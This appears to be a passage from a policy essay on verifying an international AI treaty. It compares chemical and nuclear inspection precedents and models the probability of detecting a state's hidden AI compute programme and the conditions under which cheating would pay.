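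### Who decides, and what happens next?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report facts and describe how much access they had. The Executive Council then judges whether the inspected state broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule favours inspection. Its Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all members, 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each member of its own council a veto over decisions of the treaty's technical body. The first members would be the United States and China. If the veto covered inspections or findings, either country could block an inspection of itself or a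 finding against itself.

Many findings will be unclear, and Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses. After a focused investigation, both sides could agree to tests that reveal more, or let inspectors read some of the code. In an extreme case, the treaty body could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. That would stop a violation at declared sites but could be very expensive. Other states could also impose a partial penalty when a case remains unresolved, so that no state could gain from a series of small, ambiguous violations.

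Panda and McKeon write that politics has been a greater obstacle than technology to verifying nuclear agreements, and they advise against worst-case thinking in verification. The base rates support that advice. An inspectorate that treated every unexplained cooling tower as a secret programme would be wrong roughly 100 times for each time it was right, and governments would soon stop listening to it.

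Syria shows how long the later stages can take. OPCW staff concluded years ago that Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared all its chemical weapons activities. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not produce a complete declaration. Progress came after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reports that experts from the old programme told the new authorities about one location in August 2025. OPCW staff asked for more information, postponed the visit because the area was unsafe, and went after Syria supplied the details in January 2026.

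A UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations in the previous year. At that pace, they would need about four more years to visit the rest. Syria added sites and munitions to its declaration in June, but the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) notes that 19 of the 26 issues OPCW staff had raised were still open at the end of that month. AP reported in July that the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights.

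Daley recommends that the parties to an AI agreement settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. For a hidden site, the first steps could be to bring the chips under monitoring and keep the system switched off until it has a valid proof. Closing the building would not be enough, because the owner may have copied the weights elsewhere. States would also have to agree that these steps begin automatically. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer the case to the Security Council until September 2026, about 15 months later. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 290 days.

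## How likely is a hidden programme to be found in time?

No single method is likely to find every hidden programme, so a treaty body would use several at once. If each succeeds or fails independently of the others, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose inspectors use chip accounting, satellite searches, electricity records, interviews and foreign intelligence, and each method has a 30 per cent chance of finding the programme (an invented figure). If the methods are independent, all five would fail 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. A sixth independent method with the same chance of success would raise this to 88 per cent.

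### When the methods share a weakness

Those figures hold only if the methods fail independently, and a state that controls its own records can make several methods fail together. In the example, chip accounting relies partly on the state's production figures, electricity searches on its utilities' customer records, and interviews on its staff lists. If the state falsifies all of these successfully, only satellites and foreign intelligence remain, and the chance of detection falls to 51 per cent.

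The methods can also be linked indirectly, through how careful the state is. Suppose each one works 55 per cent of the time against a careless state and 5 per cent against a disciplined one, and inspectors think the two equally likely. Each method still has a 30 per cent chance of success on average, but the combined chance is well below 83 per cent.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
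|---|---|
| Five independent methods, 30% each | 83% |
| State careless or disciplined, equally likely | 60% |
| False records defeat three of the five | 51% |
| State known to be disciplined | 23% |

An inspectorate that measured each method's success rate separately would find 30 per cent in each of the first two rows, and would wrongly calculate a combined chance of detection of 83 per cent for both. Mixing technical layers with ones that rely on people, as Baker and colleagues do, reduces the risk that the methods all fail together. A state that has learned to deceive a power sensor could still be exposed by its engineers, although a strong security service could guard the sensors and watch the engineers too.

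The chance of detection also depends on how long the programme lasts. Suppose all the methods together have a 15 per cent chance of finding it in any one year. They would then have an 80 per cent chance over ten years (1 − 0.85¹⁰), 39 per cent over three years, and 12 per cent over the 290 days that 10,000 H100e need for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The yearly chance would not be constant, since building a site leaves more traces than running one, but a shorter programme would still be less likely to be found under any realistic assumption.

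### The estimate in *AI 2040*

The most detailed public estimate comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. The deal, called Plan A, moves nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres and delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and does not expect it to happen, but predicts that it would have the effects described in the scenario if it did.

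A supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It assumes that China does this competently and that the United States competently carries out its side of Plan A. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

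The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In July the median estimate was about 1.5 million, without allowing for other states finding the chips later. The scenario's branch about a hidden Chinese programme assumes about 500,000.

Even the bottom of that range is 40 times the 5,000 H100e threshold suggested earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The range also assumes much tighter control than exists today, since by Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 already made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

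Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the Plan A scenario, describes how inspectors would find AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. The post estimates that these methods would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and assumes for planning purposes that China has hidden the other 1.5 per cent.

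### Why the hidden programme would be slow

According to the same post, a hidden programme of that size would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader questioned why it would take so long. By the reader's account, companies in an open race would have reached superintelligence in 2031, a year or so after the pause begins, but the story's hidden programme reaches it in about 2044.

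One reply is that computing power is a key driver of progress. About 100 million of the 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, so a programme with 500,000 has roughly one two-hundredth of that.

The programme's size can't be the whole explanation, though. If progress were strictly proportional to computing power, the hidden programme would need 200 years to do one year's work, but the scenario gives it about 14. It must therefore get a great deal of help, presumably because ideas leak to it and because progress depends less than proportionally on chips. If the scenario underestimates that help by a factor of five, 14 years becomes less than three.

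A decade is also too long a deadline for a treaty that requires safety proofs. A state would need that long to reach superintelligence, but it would break the treaty as soon as it ran any unverified system above the threshold. With 500,000 H100e, it could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in six days.

The authors expect detection to become more likely over time. One of them wrote that by 2040 other states would be "very confident" that no hidden programme existed, thanks to better lie detectors and ways of verifying AI work without exposing secrets. The author thought others would very likely find a programme of that size even without these tools, but was less sure of this and gave no percentage.

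Confidence that a hidden programme would be found in time depends partly on technology that may not be developed, such as good lie detectors. One author put the chance of good lie detectors at about two in three if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts, as it does in the scenario. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

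### Ideas leak more easily than chips

Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods, though not their models' weights, and a hidden programme could copy those methods. It could not copy a data centre, so Plan A would let legal developers progress mainly by adding chips while regulators hold back improvements in algorithms.

People disagree about how much this would slow algorithmic progress. The authors hoped that companies would invest less in research they had to share with competitors. A commenter reports that one of them, Romeo Dean, later accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because the chance to publish also attracts researchers.

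Another commenter expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would restrict publication by law. An author replied that Plan A already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Secrecy would not remove the danger of a hidden programme either. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials jointly guarded an extremely efficient method, each government could run it without the other's knowledge.

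Estimates of the computing power needed could also be wrong by a large factor. A commenter on Larsen's post assumed that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to simulate a human brain. The median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e could then run at least 1.5 million simulated brains. An author replied that Plan A deliberately expands legal computing power because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden programmes, and added that the 1.5 million estimate did not account for the chance of detection.

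The reply explains why a hidden programme would probably stay behind the legal frontier. The programme could still be dangerous, because nobody knows how close AI methods could come to the brain's efficiency. A participant who shares the authors' view estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having more computing power. If that is right, hidden programmes would gain little from most published ideas, but a single idea that works without more computing power might be enough to make one dangerous.

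A treaty that required safety proofs only for deployment would not restrict research. Developers working legally would keep improving their methods and publishing some of them, so a hidden programme would probably advance faster than the one in the scenario.

### When would cheating pay?

Inspectors can also succeed by persuading a state not to start. Suppose a state gains *G* if nobody finds its hidden programme and loses *P* if somebody does. With a detection chance of *p*, cheating pays on average if:

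(1 − p) × G > p × P

Rearranged, cheating pays only if:

p < G ÷ (G + P)

If the gain from a hidden programme is 10 and the penalty for being caught is 40, in the same unit, the programme is worth the risk only when the chance of detection is below a threshold of 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. At the invented detection rate of 15 per cent a year, a ten-year programme would not be worth the risk, because its chance of detection is 80 per cent. The 290-day training run would be worth the risk, because its chance of detection is 12 per cent.

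*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a slightly stricter condition, because it assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even after discovery. The threshold is then *G* ÷ *P*, or 25 per cent in the example. This assumption is often more realistic for AI, because a state that loses its hidden site may still have a copy of the weights.

The draft also explains how false alarms weaken deterrence. If states can plausibly blame an anomaly on a malfunction, a cheater has less to fear, but if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The formula can include this. If other states wrongly punish an innocent state with probability *f*, that state gains less by behaving well, and cheating pays whenever:

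p < (G + f × P) ÷ (G + P)

With *f* at 10 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 28 per cent. The draft recommends testing the system for typical false alarms before anyone relies on it, and agreeing in advance on an investigation that identifies either a technical error or a deliberate violation.

A state's gain may be much larger than 10. If a government believes a hidden system would let it dominate its rival, *G* might be 400. With the penalty still at 40, inspectors would need a 91 per cent chance of detection to deter it.

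Countries may also benefit from cheating on a small scale. One critic of the scenario argued that either country can always gain some power over the other by building AI slightly more capable than the deal allows, so fear of AI would lead them to set a lower limit and then break that one too. Another participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

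Another commenter thought that Plan A guards against the wrong kind of cheating. They argued that, historically, rivals have rarely broken agreements openly and have more often committed small, deniable violations, too minor to provoke retaliation. If a state gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses only 2 from a discovered one, say because other states respond with a protest, inspectors would need a 50 per cent chance of detection to deter it.

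The same commenter quotes Plan A's aim of 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of computing power, and asks for comparable figures for the plan's other safeguards. Verifying 99.9 per cent of 200 million H100e would still leave 200,000 unverified.

### Acting on the evidence

The penalty in the formula should be weighted by the chance that other states will impose it. In the earlier example, if they would act on only half of confirmed violations, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 20 and the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

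Plan A tries to make the penalty very large through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put data centres in Mongolia and China would put some in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, doubts that this would deter the two sides in the way nuclear weapons do. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like a judgement from a panel of experts who often disagree. The essay also points out that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes before destruction. In the story, when the two governments disagree over a new training method, their presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone.

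One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better design. The author thought openness and mutual vulnerability would still be a significant improvement on the present. That is probably true, but the penalty would still be uncertain. If punishing a rival would wreck a government's own AI industry, that government has a strong reason to decide that ambiguous evidence is not enough.

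Governments might also be too slow. A participant in the discussion imagined an Indian company publishing an incomplete account of a new training technique. American officials, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, take months to raise it, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the technique. That example concerns lawful research, but the IAEA's Board was also slow to act on a breach. It found Iran in breach in June 2025 and did not refer the case to the Security Council until September 2026, although it had far better evidence than inspectors would usually have about a hidden data centre.

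Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but doesn't give the state a reason to keep the agreement as leaders and relative power change. Friedman also objects to the term "trustless", which Plan A's supporters use for a deal that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. The parties would still have to trust the original declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. Most of the methods would depend on these, so they are shared weaknesses of the kind that lowered the figure from 83 to 51 per cent.

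According to Friedman, the authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that such a deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That could end inspections before a hidden programme is found. A 48 per cent chance over ten years is about 6 per cent a year. If inspections stopped when the deal failed, and the two risks were independent, the 80 per cent chance of finding a ten-year programme would fall to about 64 per cent.

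### How the overall judgements compare

Proposals that give inspectors the most access tend to be the most optimistic about detection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, questioning employees and examining equipment. It concludes that inspectors could make it "extremely difficult" to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed. That seems reasonable for sites the inspectors can enter, but they would not be present at a hidden site.

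In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter who wants both countries to destroy their advanced chip factories put the chance that espionage would uncover a hidden project at over 70 per cent. This is a guess about a world in which both governments have already shown that they take the danger seriously. The commenter expected whoever found the project to bomb the site, and doubted that either government would try to hide one. The commenter also thought that most hidden chips would break within about five years. The failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year at an American supercomputing centre suggests otherwise, although that sample was small.

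An author replied that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might matter more if legal development stopped, since under Plan A legal developers would have vastly more computing power. If legal development stopped in about 2030, the hidden stock could bring its owner within a few years of automating AI research by 2040, and superintelligence might follow a few years after that. The author did not think it was obvious which plan would turn out better.

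In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues take a position between these views. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states put it into effect today, but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. Baker and colleagues, at RAND, are more cautious about both device-based and people-based methods.

| Source | What the judgement covers | Judgement |
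|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Unapproved training with inspectors on site | Extremely difficult to hide |
| Commenter on *AI 2040* | Hidden project after states destroy chip factories | Over 70% chance that espionage finds it |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Chinese diversion begun a year before a deal | 0.1–1.4% of world computing power without unambiguous evidence; over a decade to superintelligence |
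| Scher and colleagues | Route to superintelligence under MIRI's draft | Technically blocked if started today, less securely later |
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale violations of any kind | Device-based methods probably still circumventable; people-based methods uncertain |

The sources disagree less than they appear to in the table, because they address different questions. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a state could hide hundreds of thousands of chips, but they rely on the state being unable to do much with them for years. Baker and colleagues ask whether inspectors could verify that no large-scale violation had happened. That standard is much harder to meet, and it is closer to what a treaty based on safety proofs would need. A hidden site could therefore be tolerable under Plan A but a serious failure under such a treaty.
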